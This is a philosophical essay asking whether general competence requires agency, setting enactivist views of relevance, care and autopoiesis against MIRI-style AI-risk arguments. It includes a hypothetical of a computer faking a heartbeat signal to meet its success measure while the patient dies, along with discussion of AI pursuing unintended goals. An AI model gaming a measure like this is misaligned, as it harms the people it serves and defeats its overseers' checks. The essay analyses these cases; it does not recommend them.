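# Does general competence require agency? The enactivist and AI-risk arguments compared

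## What is being claimed when general competence is said to require agency?

General competence is the ability to succeed at a wide and open-ended range of tasks, including ones a system's designer did not foresee. A person who can cook a meal, settle a quarrel and find another way home when the trains stop has a good deal of it, while a pocket calculator has none. Agency is, broadly, the capacity to act. Whether anything could have general competence without agency is a question for the philosophy of mind, and it has become a practical one now that companies are trying to build machines that can do anything a person can. Two groups of writers who agree on little else hold that general competence requires agency, or at least that it is unlikely to exist without it.

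Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, compares organisms with computer programs and concludes that "without agency" there is "no true general intelligence". Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, wrote that an AI's weakness at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and its lack of anything resembling desire were "two sides of the same coin". Both link competence to agency, but Jaeger holds that programs cannot be agents and infers that they will not become generally intelligent. Soares expects programs to become good at long tasks and infers that they will start to pursue outcomes, possibly against their makers' wishes.

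Jaeger's argument belongs to a tradition that runs through phenomenology and enactivism. Phenomenology is the branch of philosophy that starts from experience as people live it. Its main figures here are Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and Hubert Dreyfus drew on both in his long critique of AI. Enactivism joins phenomenology to theoretical biology and holds that cognition is the activity by which a living being makes sense of its world. Roughly, the argument is that any real situation contains far more facts than a system could examine, so coping with it means picking out the few that matter. Facts matter only to a being with something at stake, and enactivists trace that stake to a living body that has to keep itself alive. A system with nothing at stake may therefore do well at problems that people have already defined for it, but it will lack general competence.

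The AI-risk theorists argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophe by pursuing goals people did not intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell are among the best known, and Soares works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) reports that the organisation's leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon. These theorists argue that hard tasks take a long time and that unexpected events keep disrupting plans along the way. A system that finishes such tasks must keep adjusting its actions to reach its goal, so training for success tends to produce systems that do this. Such a system behaves as if it wants something, which may differ from what its makers intended. Some of these writers also argue from the theory of rational choice, without appealing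 to training. The group is not unanimous. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* reviews Comprehensive AI Services, a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler in which very capable AI could take the form of many separate services, with no single power-seeking agent among them.

### Goals, wanting, agency and concern

The claim is hard to assess largely because "agency" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines the standard conception as the capacity for intentional action, but adds that beings without this capacity may be agents too. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes an intentional agent as one that acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. It then applies a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: if talk of beliefs and desires is useful in explaining a system, perhaps even indispensable, that is good evidence that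 the system really is such an agent. Engineers have often used weaker definitions. A well-known textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. If agency meant only this, the claim that general competence requires it would be trivially true, since anything that copes with tasks in the world has to take in information and act.

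In the barest sense, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour aims at. The destination in a car's navigation device is a goal in this sense, although the driver typed it in. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) allows an agent's goals to be set from outside, like this one, or generated by the system itself. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry treats it as an accident of language that we use the word "goal" for both evolved creatures and digital systems. He thinks the goals of evolved creatures are drives that hold across contexts and come with an impulse to self-preservation, while those of digital systems are narrow targets with no self behind them.

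Behavioural wanting is reliable steering towards an outcome despite obstacles, whatever goes on inside the system. Soares uses "want" in this sense and illustrates it with a blender. If a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk of its goals, though nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. In a more ordinary example, *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a driver who has memorised a list of turns, and so struggles off the familiar route, with one who has learned the street map and can plot a new route.

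Wanting of this kind comes in degrees. A thermostat keeps a house between 70 and 74°F in most weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely. Yudkowsky and Soares place a digger wasp a step higher. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched one drag a cricket to the mouth of her burrow and go inside to inspect it. Each time he moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, about forty times in all. A wasp from another colony of the same species skipped the inspection after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. The second wasp's behaviour looks more like wanting, because she dropped a failing method but kept pursuing the same goal.

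The enactivist notion, autonomous agency, requires much more. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions. The system must define itself as an individual distinct from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the line. It must be a source of activity, regulating its own exchanges with the environment. And it must do this according to norms, which on their account come from what the system needs in order to keep existing. Their model case is a very simple living thing, and a bacterium swimming towards sugar shows how the conditions fit together. Its chemistry builds its membrane and other parts, and makes sugar good for it and some other substances bad, and the bacterium moves accordingly. The condition on activity rules out cases such as a nurse turning over a hospital patient, where the movement serves the patient's needs but the patient has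 not acted.

Concern means that how things turn out matters to the system itself. A parent at a noisy party notices her child crying in the next room because the child matters to her, without first ranking the sounds by importance. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), which uses Heidegger's analysis of care as the basic character of human life, gives falling in love as another example of how what people care about draws them in before they have worked out its usefulness.

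A chess program can fit one of these notions well without fitting the other. MIRI uses Stockfish, the leading chess program, as an example of goal-oriented behaviour because it plays to win against any opponent and changes its plans whenever something blocks them. Within chess, this is a strong form of behavioural wanting. Yet Stockfish does not maintain itself, and nothing happens to it if it loses. The bacterium, by contrast, has to keep itself alive but has very few ways to get around an obstacle.

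### Large language models and reinforcement learning

The machines at issue today are mostly large language models and products built on them. A large language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) explains the training with the phrase "Elephants don't play". A network with random weights might favour "purple" as the next word. The training text has "chess", so an algorithm changes every weight slightly to make "chess" more probable, then repeats the process with other text. After a very large number of these corrections, the network can continue most texts sensibly. It writes at length by adding each new word to its input and running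 again.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from a score instead of from text to imitate. A person, a second model or a program that checks answers rates the model's attempts at a task, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Barandiaran and Almendros compare one version to a culinary critic who cannot cook but has developed good taste. The critic ranks the dishes, and the cook improves without being shown a recipe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from later training of this kind and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. Developers also give models memory, tools such as a web browser, and prompts to plan and to check their own work. They sell the result as an "AI agent", but that label doesn't establish whether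 the system is an agent in either of the narrower senses.

Enactivists and AI-risk theorists focus on different aspects of this procedure. Barandiaran and Almendros emphasize that the measure of error comes from outside the model, so the model never generates a norm of its own and has no concern for whether it reaches a goal. AI-risk theorists care less about where the score came from than about what sort of system results from many rounds in which only successful attempts counted.

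### Four strengths of "requires"

To say that competence requires agency can mean at least four things, and they call for quite different evidence.

| Strength | What it means | A parallel | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True by definition | The full meaning of "general competence" already includes agency | A bachelor is unmarried | No observation; one can only argue for a better definition |
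| Part of what competence is | Being competent consists partly in being an agent, even if the word alone does not show it | Holding a conversation consists partly in listening | One clear case of general competence without agency |
| Causal necessity | Agency is a separate thing, but nothing produces competence without it | Petrol engines need oxygen to run | One system that became competent by another route |
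| Strong tendency | Selection or training for competence usually brings agency along | Fast-swimming animals are usually streamlined | Many competent systems without agency, from ordinary training |

The easiest reading to slip into makes agency part of the definition of general competence. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) gathers several published definitions of general intelligence and finds that most of them assume agency. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and Andrea Roli and colleagues require a truly general AI to identify and refine its goals without human help. Roli's definition makes the claim true, but this establishes little. A machine that did every task anyone gave it, foreseen or not, but never set itself a goal would not count as generally intelligent, and its effect on the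 world would be the same whatever it was called. Ben Goertzel's requirement that a system handle situations quite unlike those its creators anticipated leaves more of the question open.

The lower rows of the table matter most to someone designing a machine. If agency is part of general competence, no generally competent machine can lack it. If competence only tends to come with agency, a design like Drexler's could still avoid it, but people would have to choose that design and keep to it even though ordinary training tends to produce agency.

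Jaeger lists seven minimal marks of general intelligence, among them reasoning, learning, common sense and "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". He remarks that by this definition the prospect of artificial general intelligence hinges on whether an algorithm can set its own goals. That alone would make the link between intelligence and agency a matter of vocabulary, but he also argues that an organism has to sort what is relevant from what is not in order to stay alive, and that nothing is relevant in itself to an algorithm. On that argument agency is part of what competence is, and this is the version of the claim that deserves a test. Jaeger hedges about the prospects for general intelligence, which he calls "extremely unlikely" within present methods and more likely to come from a biological laboratory, but he does not soften the link between intelligence and agency.

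Other writers in the same tradition accept the enactivist view of agency but do not draw Jaeger's conclusion about competence. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents, but grant that they produce results very similar to those that require high intelligence in people. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) credits the models with more, citing proofs of open mathematical problems and drug candidates confirmed in laboratory experiments, and still finds no true linguistic agency in them. So the enactivist definition of agency can be right even if Jaeger is wrong that general competence requires agency.

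Soares is harder to place because the strength of his claim varies within a single post. He calls the connection "almost tautological". He says that to imagine success at long tasks without more wanting is to imagine a contradiction, "or at least an extreme surprise", and a little later that the way to hit distant targets in a surprising world is "probably" to become something that keeps reorienting towards them. His central claim is close to true by definition. If behavioural wanting means bringing about an outcome despite obstacles, then any system that by itself brings about distant outcomes in a world full of obstacles has it. But this does not show that the wanting outlasts the task, or that its target is anything other than what the user asked for, and the fear of catastrophe depends on some further claim of this kind. The argument also does not cover a model that only suggests a way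 round each obstacle when its user asks, because the user then does at least part of the steering.

The later statements lean towards claiming a tendency, but not consistently. MIRI calls long-range problem-solving "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour, then describes goal-orientedness as "very close to necessary" and as a strong default in smarter-than-human AI. *Learning to Want*, another part of the online material by Yudkowsky and Soares, says most plainly that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things "will tend to cause" them to want things. Soares is therefore best read as claiming that training strongly tends to produce agency, though part of his claim is close to a definition.

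Both placements are provisional, and later sections test them. Jaeger's depends on whether telling what is relevant requires concern, and Soares's depends on what training produces. As they stand, Jaeger is speaking of autonomous agency and Soares of behavioural wanting, and they also mean different things by "requires". Independent agreement between such different thinkers would ordinarily be some evidence for their conclusion. Do the two arguments reach the same conclusion, and if so, does each make the other more believable?

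## Why would knowing what is relevant require caring about something?

Jaeger's view that competence requires agency depends on the claim that nothing is relevant to a system with no stake in anything. The relevance problem is how a system picks out the few things that matter in its situation without examining everything. Programmers ran into this problem when they tried to make robots plan, and their failures led some philosophers to conclude that a machine would have to care about something to cope with ordinary life.

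### The frame problem

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the "frame problem", a difficulty with planning by logic. Planning programs of the time described the world as a set of sentences and deduced from them what would be true after an action. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates the difficulty with the example of moving a blue thing onto something else. Logic alone does not establish that the thing will still be blue after the move, so the programmer has to add an axiom saying so. Picking the thing up needs another axiom about colour, and giving it to someone needs a third. A general axiom that blue things stay blue would be false, because people sometimes paint them. A robot with fifty kinds of action and a hundred properties to track could need five thousand axioms, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves a property unchanged.

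One remedy, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson proposed in 1971, was to have the program treat everything as unchanged except what an action's definition lists. Dennett objects that nobody ever does just one thing. When he carries his midnight snack of turkey to the table on a plate, a program whose definition of carrying covers only the plate will infer that the turkey is still in the kitchen. The programmer can patch the definition, but the patch will cause errors in other cases.

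Dennett thought these troubles with axioms were a symptom of a deeper problem, which he illustrated with a story about three robots. The first, R1, whose only task is to fend for itself, learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The next model, R2D1, can label each consequence as relevant or irrelevant, but the bomb explodes while it is still outside the room, telling its designers that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences it has found to be irrelevant.

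R2D1 fails because it has to examine each consequence to find out whether it is relevant. Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, had noticed the same problem with logic programs in general. Every new axiom allows a program to prove more, so axioms about relevance don't remove the unwanted conclusions. They only add further conclusions stating that the unwanted ones are irrelevant. Better knowledge would not help either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect: 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 needs only the last of these, but it can't tell that from the probabilities alone.

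The programmer also cannot solve this by stating the problem more fully. McCarthy illustrated this with the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who have to cross a river in a boat that seats two. Someone who hears the puzzle might suggest using a bridge half a mile upstream. If the puzzler rules out bridges, he might suggest a helicopter, and when he hears the solution he might object that the boat may leak. People normally know without being told to ignore these possibilities, but if someone mentioned that the boat had no oars, they would immediately see that this mattered.

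Philosophers now mostly use "frame problem" for the wider difficulty. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the problem of explaining how "non-magical systems" think and act in ways that are sensitive to relevance, which changes with context. Such systems include people. Dennett called it everyone's problem and said that he had no solution.

### The regress

Minsky suggested storing descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, objected that the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. To do that, it would have to select the facts that are relevant to identifying the situation. Another stored description could list those facts, but the program would then have to recognise when that description applied, and so on without end.

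Rules of conduct run into the same regress. The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, in *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing*, uses the rule "be kind" as his example. Being kind to one's own child differs from being kind to a student or a stranger. Further rules could say what kindness requires in each case, but somebody would still have to judge which case this is, and a rule for making that judgement would also take judgement to apply. Vervaeke follows the philosopher H. I. Brown in concluding that applying rules ultimately depends on a skill of judgement that does not consist in applying a rule.

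The regress is a strong argument against building a mind entirely out of stored facts and explicit rules. At some point the system has to respond to its situation without first looking up how to respond. But the regress leaves open what makes such a response possible, and concern is only one candidate. The robots that Rodney Brooks built at MIT in the 1980s kept no internal description of the world and reacted directly to what their sensors picked up, so no regress could start in them. Dreyfus objected that they reacted only to a few fixed features of their surroundings and so never had to determine what was relevant. A thermostat avoids the regress just as easily, but avoiding it is much harder when what is relevant keeps changing.

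Dennett thought the missing ingredient was learning. He observed that programs that relied on stored situations did well while the world followed the expected patterns but behaved like insects when it did not, and that a designer had to improve them after each failure. He expected this to continue until such programs could learn from their own errors. Dreyfus agreed that learning was essential but thought that what a being learns to notice depends on what it needs.

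### Needs, projects and giving a damn

Dreyfus set out his case against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), reissued in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He took from Heidegger the idea that people do not first encounter bare facts and then decide which ones matter. Heidegger warned that if the mind had to attach values to meaningless facts, the values would be more meaningless facts. R2D1's labels illustrate this, since each one was something else for the robot to process.

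According to Dreyfus, a being's needs, interests and bodily abilities already shape which parts of a situation stand out to it. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners and the chalk marks on the desks, but attends to the chalk marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, she feels drawn to open a window, without wondering whether her writing on the board has affected the windows. Her experience of classrooms has taught her which changes matter, and she takes everything else to be unchanged.

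The relevance of facts from outside the familiar setting is harder to explain. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, its jockey, its past performance and the competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may just have quarrelled with the owner. Experienced bettors can see that such a fact matters when they come across it, although nobody could have listed all such facts beforehand. Dreyfus admitted that this ability seems magical if one thinks of the mind as a computer searching through its beliefs.

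By 2007 he believed that the neuroscientist Walter Freeman had found a way to explain it. Freeman studied how rabbits smell. When a hungry rabbit finds food by sniffing, connections between neurons in its olfactory bulb, a part of the brain that handles smells, grow stronger. The better the food satisfies the rabbit's need, the more they strengthen. When the rabbit is next hungry and meets a similar smell, activity across the whole bulb settles into a pattern that readies it to eat. Freeman reported that these patterns correspond more to what a smell means for the animal than to the smell itself, and that learning one new smell shifts the patterns for all the others. The rabbit therefore has no list to search, because its past successes and failures have reshaped the part of the brain it uses to perceive.

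In Freeman's model, needs determine how much each experience changes the brain. Dreyfus added in a note that the model must be supplemented with a form of reinforcement learning, in which the brain learns to expect a reward and tries something else when the expectation drops. But if the role of needs is to set the strength of learning, a score that someone else supplies might fill the same role. Dreyfus did not rule this out. He concluded that a machine able to act intelligently in the human world would have to include a model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, desires, pleasures, pains and cultural background. He thought such a model had no chance of being built, but he did not argue that it would fail to make things significant for the machine merely because programmers had put it there.

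Dreyfus's student John Haugeland made the same point in his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language", where he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He drew his evidence from how people understand what they read. Some sentences require only common sense, such as "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", where the grammar does not settle whether the coat or the bathtub was wet. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) reports that ChatGPT interprets this sentence correctly and can explain why.

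Haugeland thought that other passages required more than this. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, reproduces his story of a friend who kept a white rat as a pet. The rat usually followed her around campus, but one day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled out the rat, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", some suggesting that a person is simple or stupid and others that she is bashful. To choose correctly, a translator has to see that the friend was embarrassed. Haugeland argued that only a being with a sense of itself that matters to it and that events can compromise can understand embarrassment. He also doubted that programmers could postpone such cases as literary refinements, since everyday language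 may be just as demanding.

The story shows that a translator needs to know a great deal about embarrassment, but it is less clear that the translator must be able to feel it. People who have never had stage fright can usually recognise it in a story, and a reader could learn from other stories when people feel embarrassed and how they behave. Suppose a program with no sense of itself chose the right German word here and in thousands of similar cases. One could still hold that it did not understand what it translated. Lemelin takes roughly this position. He grants that language models appear to pass all of Haugeland's tests except caring, but argues that a system that does not care is not really reading, however sophisticated its handling of the text. But general competence means succeeding at tasks, and the program would have done that by producing a good translation, whether or not it understood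 the story.

### Small worlds and large ones

In a 2012 paper, Vervaeke, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards tried to say how relevance could be explained. In the process they call relevance realization, a system homes in on the information it needs for its goals and ignores nearly everything else without checking it first. Vervaeke illustrates how this depends on goals with the statement "Today will be windy". Its logical implications are the same for everyone, but someone who plans to go sailing draws different conclusions from it than someone who wants to fly a kite, and someone who plans to stay in and watch films may draw none.

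A theory cannot list what is relevant, because relevant things have no property in common. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), which Vervaeke co-wrote, compares relevance with fitness in biology. No trait makes an animal fit in every environment, but biologists can still explain how natural selection fits animals to their environments. The 2012 paper describes a similar process within a single mind, in which opposed strategies compete. A person hunting for lost keys can search one drawer thoroughly or glance round the whole house. She switches when her current method stops working, and her sense of where to look changes as she goes. Similar trade-offs arise between trying something new and relying on what has worked before, and between being efficient and being prepared for surprises.

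Jaeger and colleagues add a distinction between small and large worlds, taken from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, the problem is already defined. A chess player knows the possible positions, the legal moves and what counts as winning. In a large world, nobody has defined the problem, and clues are scarce and ambiguous. A woman whose elderly father keeps falling has a large-world problem. Before she can solve it, she has to decide what sort of problem it is, which might be one about the stairs, his medicines or his living alone. Rules of thumb help once she has decided, but they cannot make the decision, because she has to know what kind of problem she faces to choose which rules to use. If she treated the decision as a search through all the possible ways of seeing the problem, she would first have to define that search, and the regress would start again.

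Jaeger and colleagues conclude that algorithms are confined to small worlds, because a programmer has to supply the frame within which an algorithm works. Supplying several frames, with rules for choosing between them, only produces a larger frame. Organisms can do their own framing because they have goals. Jaeger and colleagues write that if nothing in your world is good or bad, "you cannot realize what is relevant for you".

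This argument moves too quickly from the program to the problems it faces. A robot's code may be finite and exact, but its camera takes in whatever happens to be in the street, so calling the code formal does not settle how well the robot will cope there. Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms might superficially mimic relevance realization while missing part of it. Only evidence could show how much they miss and whether it matters for getting things done. Researchers in the tradition also disagree about where goals come in. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the earlier work on competing strategies treated relevance realization as a computation and assumed that the agent had goals without explaining how it got them. They regard this as a defect to repair, but it also suggests that the process could run on any goals, wherever they came from.

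### The argument from relevance to concern

Put together, these writers' arguments come to something like this:

1. To succeed at open-ended tasks, a system has to pick out what is relevant in situations that nobody has defined for it in advance.
2. Things are relevant only in relation to ends.
3. These ends must be the system's own, in the sense that it has a stake in how things turn out.
4. Therefore a system with general competence must have concern.

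The first premise is secure. If a designer could foresee everything relevant to a task, the task would not be open-ended, and Dennett's robots show what happens when a system tries to consider everything. The second premise also looks right, so long as "ends" includes finding things out as well as getting things done. But together these premises establish only that a generally competent system needs ends of some kind, and the destination in a car's navigation device would count as one.

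The case for concern in particular therefore depends on the third premise, which its supporters tend to build into their description of the problem. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), a paper on designing robots along enactivist lines, treats meaning and relevance as the same thing and takes the task to be engineering agents that are "the source of their own values, needs and goals". By that standard, a system that works towards other people's ends fails however well it sorts the relevant from the irrelevant. Jaeger and colleagues' phrase "relevant for you" has a similar effect. But a road closure is relevant to delivering a parcel whether or not the courier cares about the parcel, and the first premise needs only relevance to the task.

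### Could the ends be borrowed?

The obvious objection to the third premise is that a system could judge relevance by ends that someone gave it. Navigation devices already do this in the small world of roads. R1, the robot in Dennett's story, is a more interesting case. Its task was to fend for itself and the battery was its own energy supply, so it had about as direct an interest in the outcome as a robot could have. That interest did not help it infer that the bomb would come out with the battery. It needed a better way of applying what it knew to its plan, which would have worked equally well if the battery had belonged to another robot. Enactivists will reply that R1 had no real stake, because its designers had merely given it the task of looking after itself. Perhaps so, but they then need to explain what a real stake would have added. Dreyfus's account is that needs guide learning,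 but a reward that somebody else sets can guide learning too.

Human examples are of little use here because nobody can test a person who cares about nothing. An accountant can sort a client's receipts according to the client's goals without any interest in the client's business, but she still cares about her fee and her reputation, and probably about doing the job properly.

Some writers sympathetic to Haugeland concede much of the objection. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence*, a 2026 post on his remark about computers, describes current AI as extraordinarily good at answering "How?" but unable to ask "Why?". Such a system finds effective means to ends that people supply, which it could hardly do without telling what is relevant to those ends. On this description, an indifferent machine lacks the ability to judge which ends are worth pursuing. That may be a serious lack, but a machine can succeed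 at a wide range of tasks without that ability.

Jaeger and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning also assesses outcomes and improves, but only within a small world, because someone outside has to provide the goal. As stated, this is unconvincing, since a goal that comes from outside can be as open-ended as "keep this patient well". But nobody knows how to give a machine such a goal directly. A programmer can only supply a measure of it, and that measure can fail.

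The mathematician David Spivak gives the clearest version of this reply in *Who cares about a computation?* (2026). He imagines a computer that is in charge of a patient and is told that success means detecting a heartbeat. The computer might install a device that makes the sound of a heartbeat, and keep counting this as success while the patient dies. A person who cared about the patient would realise that the sound no longer showed whether the patient was alive, and would rush to check. The programmers could add further conditions, perhaps that the patient must also be breathing or that the sensor must be touching the patient's chest. But each condition is another measure that could be met while the patient's health failed, so specifying goals leads to the same kind of regress that Vervaeke describes for rules about being kind.

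Spivak thinks carers escape this regress even though no objective covers everything they answer to. On his provisional account, to care about something is to see a possibility for it, such as a happy life for a child, and to stay faithful to that possibility beyond any particular model, measurement or goal. If a measurement turns out to be misleading, the carer changes it.

This argument improves on the earlier ones. The rules of chess fully define checkmate, so a chess program never has to check whether its measure of success is wrong. A nurse does, and so would a machine doing a nurse's job in unforeseen conditions. General competence must therefore include some ability to treat a given measure as fallible.

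Whether that ability requires concern is a separate question. The computer in Spivak's example handled relevance fairly well. To fake a heartbeat, it had to work out which features of the room affected the detector and which it could ignore. It failed the patient because it pursued a different end from the one people intended. Spivak mentions the "paperclip maximizer", Bostrom's imaginary machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. AI-risk theorists fear such a machine because it would be so competent. The heartbeat case is evidence against the competence of systems with borrowed ends only if competence includes doing what the person who set the task meant.

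Even on that generous reading, the computer may not need a stake. It would have done better if it had represented what the heartbeat was a sign of and treated the detector's reading as evidence about the patient. Spivak could answer, correctly, that any particular check of this kind is one more condition that somebody has to supply. But his argument does not exclude the possibility that a system might learn the general habit of working out what a measure is for, while other people still supplied the end.

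The claim that the ends must be the system's "own" is also ambiguous. The nurse's end, the patient's recovery, did not originate with her, but she has taken it up and holds to it when the chart looks fine and the patient does not. Spivak allows for this when he says that one person can hand care over to another, provided the other takes it up. His example therefore supports the claim that a competent system must hold to an end even when the measures of it fail, but not the stronger claim that the end must arise from the system's own needs, as a bacterium's interest in sugar does. A machine with needs of its own might even serve the patient worse. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* quotes Blake Elias, who points out that machines that can care might not care about the things people care about.

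Spivak's best case for concern is his account of holding on to an end. He imagines an AI that looks after the servers it runs on. He thinks their decline would have to bother the AI, and mending them would have to be the easiest way to stop the bother. Tracking their condition, however accurately, would not be enough. Hunger and worry work roughly like this in people, and are hard to switch off without changing something in the world. Spivak attributes this to evolution, because organisms whose signals were wrong or easy to override did not last. He does not know how to specify such a signal for a machine, but he bets that someone will invent a machine that cares, and he sees no reason in principle why it could not run on a computer.

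If he is right about how these signals work, concern keeps a capable system from accepting a substitute for what it was supposed to achieve, a role in general competence that the first two premises left out. That makes the third premise plausible as a claim about one way of achieving competence, perhaps the only way found so far, but it does not show that no other way exists. Enactivists make the stronger claim that the signals work in organisms because a living body has to keep itself going and will die if it fails, and that nothing could matter to a system that did not face this risk.

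## Why would caring require a living, self-maintaining system?

The enactivist case that only living things can care begins with a definition of life. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that a living thing is a system that continuously produces its own parts and boundary. They called this autopoiesis, from the Greek words for "self" and "making".

Their model case was a single cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell make both the enzymes that keep those reactions going and the membrane around them. Without the membrane, the chemicals would drift apart and the reactions would stop. A car factory, by contrast, relies on other firms for its walls and machines. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) trace the idea back to Immanuel Kant, who described a tree as both cause and effect of itself.

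### Something to lose

This definition doesn't include caring. Enactivists take the link between self-maintenance and caring from the philosopher Hans Jonas, a student of Heidegger who wrote a few years before Maturana and Varela. Jonas considered a torpedo that senses its target and corrects its course when the target moves. The torpedo has a simple form of behavioural wanting, but Jonas denied that it had a purpose of its own, because such a machine exists whether it is running or switched off. He argued that an organism exists only as long as it keeps going and so, "threatened with extinction, it is concerned in existing".

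A cell lasts only because it keeps replacing parts that break down. Some events help it do this and others hinder it, regardless of what anyone outside the cell decides. Jonas inferred that these events are good or bad for the cell itself, whose minimum concern is to keep existing. A stone can also be destroyed, but it has no stake in anything because it does nothing to stay whole.

Froese and Ziemke accept this inference but concede in a footnote that it is not logically necessary. They want readers to judge it by the coherence of the theory it makes possible. That is a reasonable way to defend a hypothesis, but it can't rule out other sources of concern.

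### Better and worse

Self-production alone gives only a crude standard for what is good or bad for a cell. A cell either produces itself or does not, so all events that leave it alive are equally good, and a slowly starving cell is doing as well as one surrounded by food. An event that kills the cell cannot be bad for it, because the cell no longer exists.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, added a further requirement, adaptivity. A cell can survive only within some range of conditions, and its state may be moving towards or away from the edge of that range. An adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances, tell which way it is moving when it gets close to the edge, and it acts to reverse a dangerous trend. A cell with a very thick wall might survive a great deal without registering any danger, and so without being adaptive. In Froese and Ziemke's summary,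 self-production gives an organism a uniform norm and adaptivity gives it graded ones. Thompson (2012), who helped to found enactivism, agrees that self-production alone cannot ground purposes, and holds that without adaptivity nothing would be recognisably alive.

The usual example is a bacterium in water that contains more sugar in one direction than in another. As the bacterium swims, its sensors register whether the sugar concentration is rising. If it is, the bacterium keeps going; if not, it tumbles, ends up facing another way and tries again. Because its runs towards the sugar last longer than its runs away from it, the bacterium gradually gets closer, without having a map of the water. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that, for the bacterium, there is only a single quantity that goes up or down as its flagella turn.

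In Di Paolo's terms, the edge of the bacterium's range is the point where it can no longer fuel its own repair. A falling sugar level is a tendency towards that edge, which the bacterium reverses by tumbling. Sugar is food for this bacterium only because of its metabolism, and would mean nothing to an organism that could not digest it. Enactivists call this process sense-making and think it answers the relevance problem, because the bacterium never has to collect neutral facts about the water and then label some of them important, as Dennett's robot R2D1 did.

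A bacterium responds only to sugar and a handful of other chemicals, so Dreyfus's objection to Brooks's robots applies to it too. Being alive may give an organism a stake in what happens to it, but not much ability to recognise what affects that stake in an unfamiliar situation.

Enactivists also think a system must be precarious to care about anything, meaning that it will cease to exist unless it keeps acting to maintain itself. Suppose a bacterium's membrane and enzymes never wore out and needed no fuel. It might still swim towards sugar, but its survival would not depend on getting there. Enactivists therefore hold that sugar has value for a real bacterium partly because the bacterium could die without it.

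### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues used these ideas to define autonomous agency. Their definition requires individuality (being a distinct system), interactional asymmetry (being a source of activity) and normativity (acting by norms of one's own). They tested these three conditions on five cases.

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
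| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water passively | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten kept warm by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts concern particular interactions. The person with the tremor is an agent when she picks up a cup, but the tremor is not one of her actions.

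Interactional asymmetry is the hardest condition to state, because influence between a system and its environment always runs both ways. It can't simply mean that the agent supplies the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Barandiaran and colleagues express the condition with three equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

- dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
- dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
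- Δp = H(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical and would apply equally well to the Earth and the Moon. The third adds that, at certain times, the agent's own state changes some of those conditions. For example, the rock holds up a diver on a cliff until she pushes off with her legs and goes into free fall. Someone blown off the same cliff falls in much the same way but did not cause the change.

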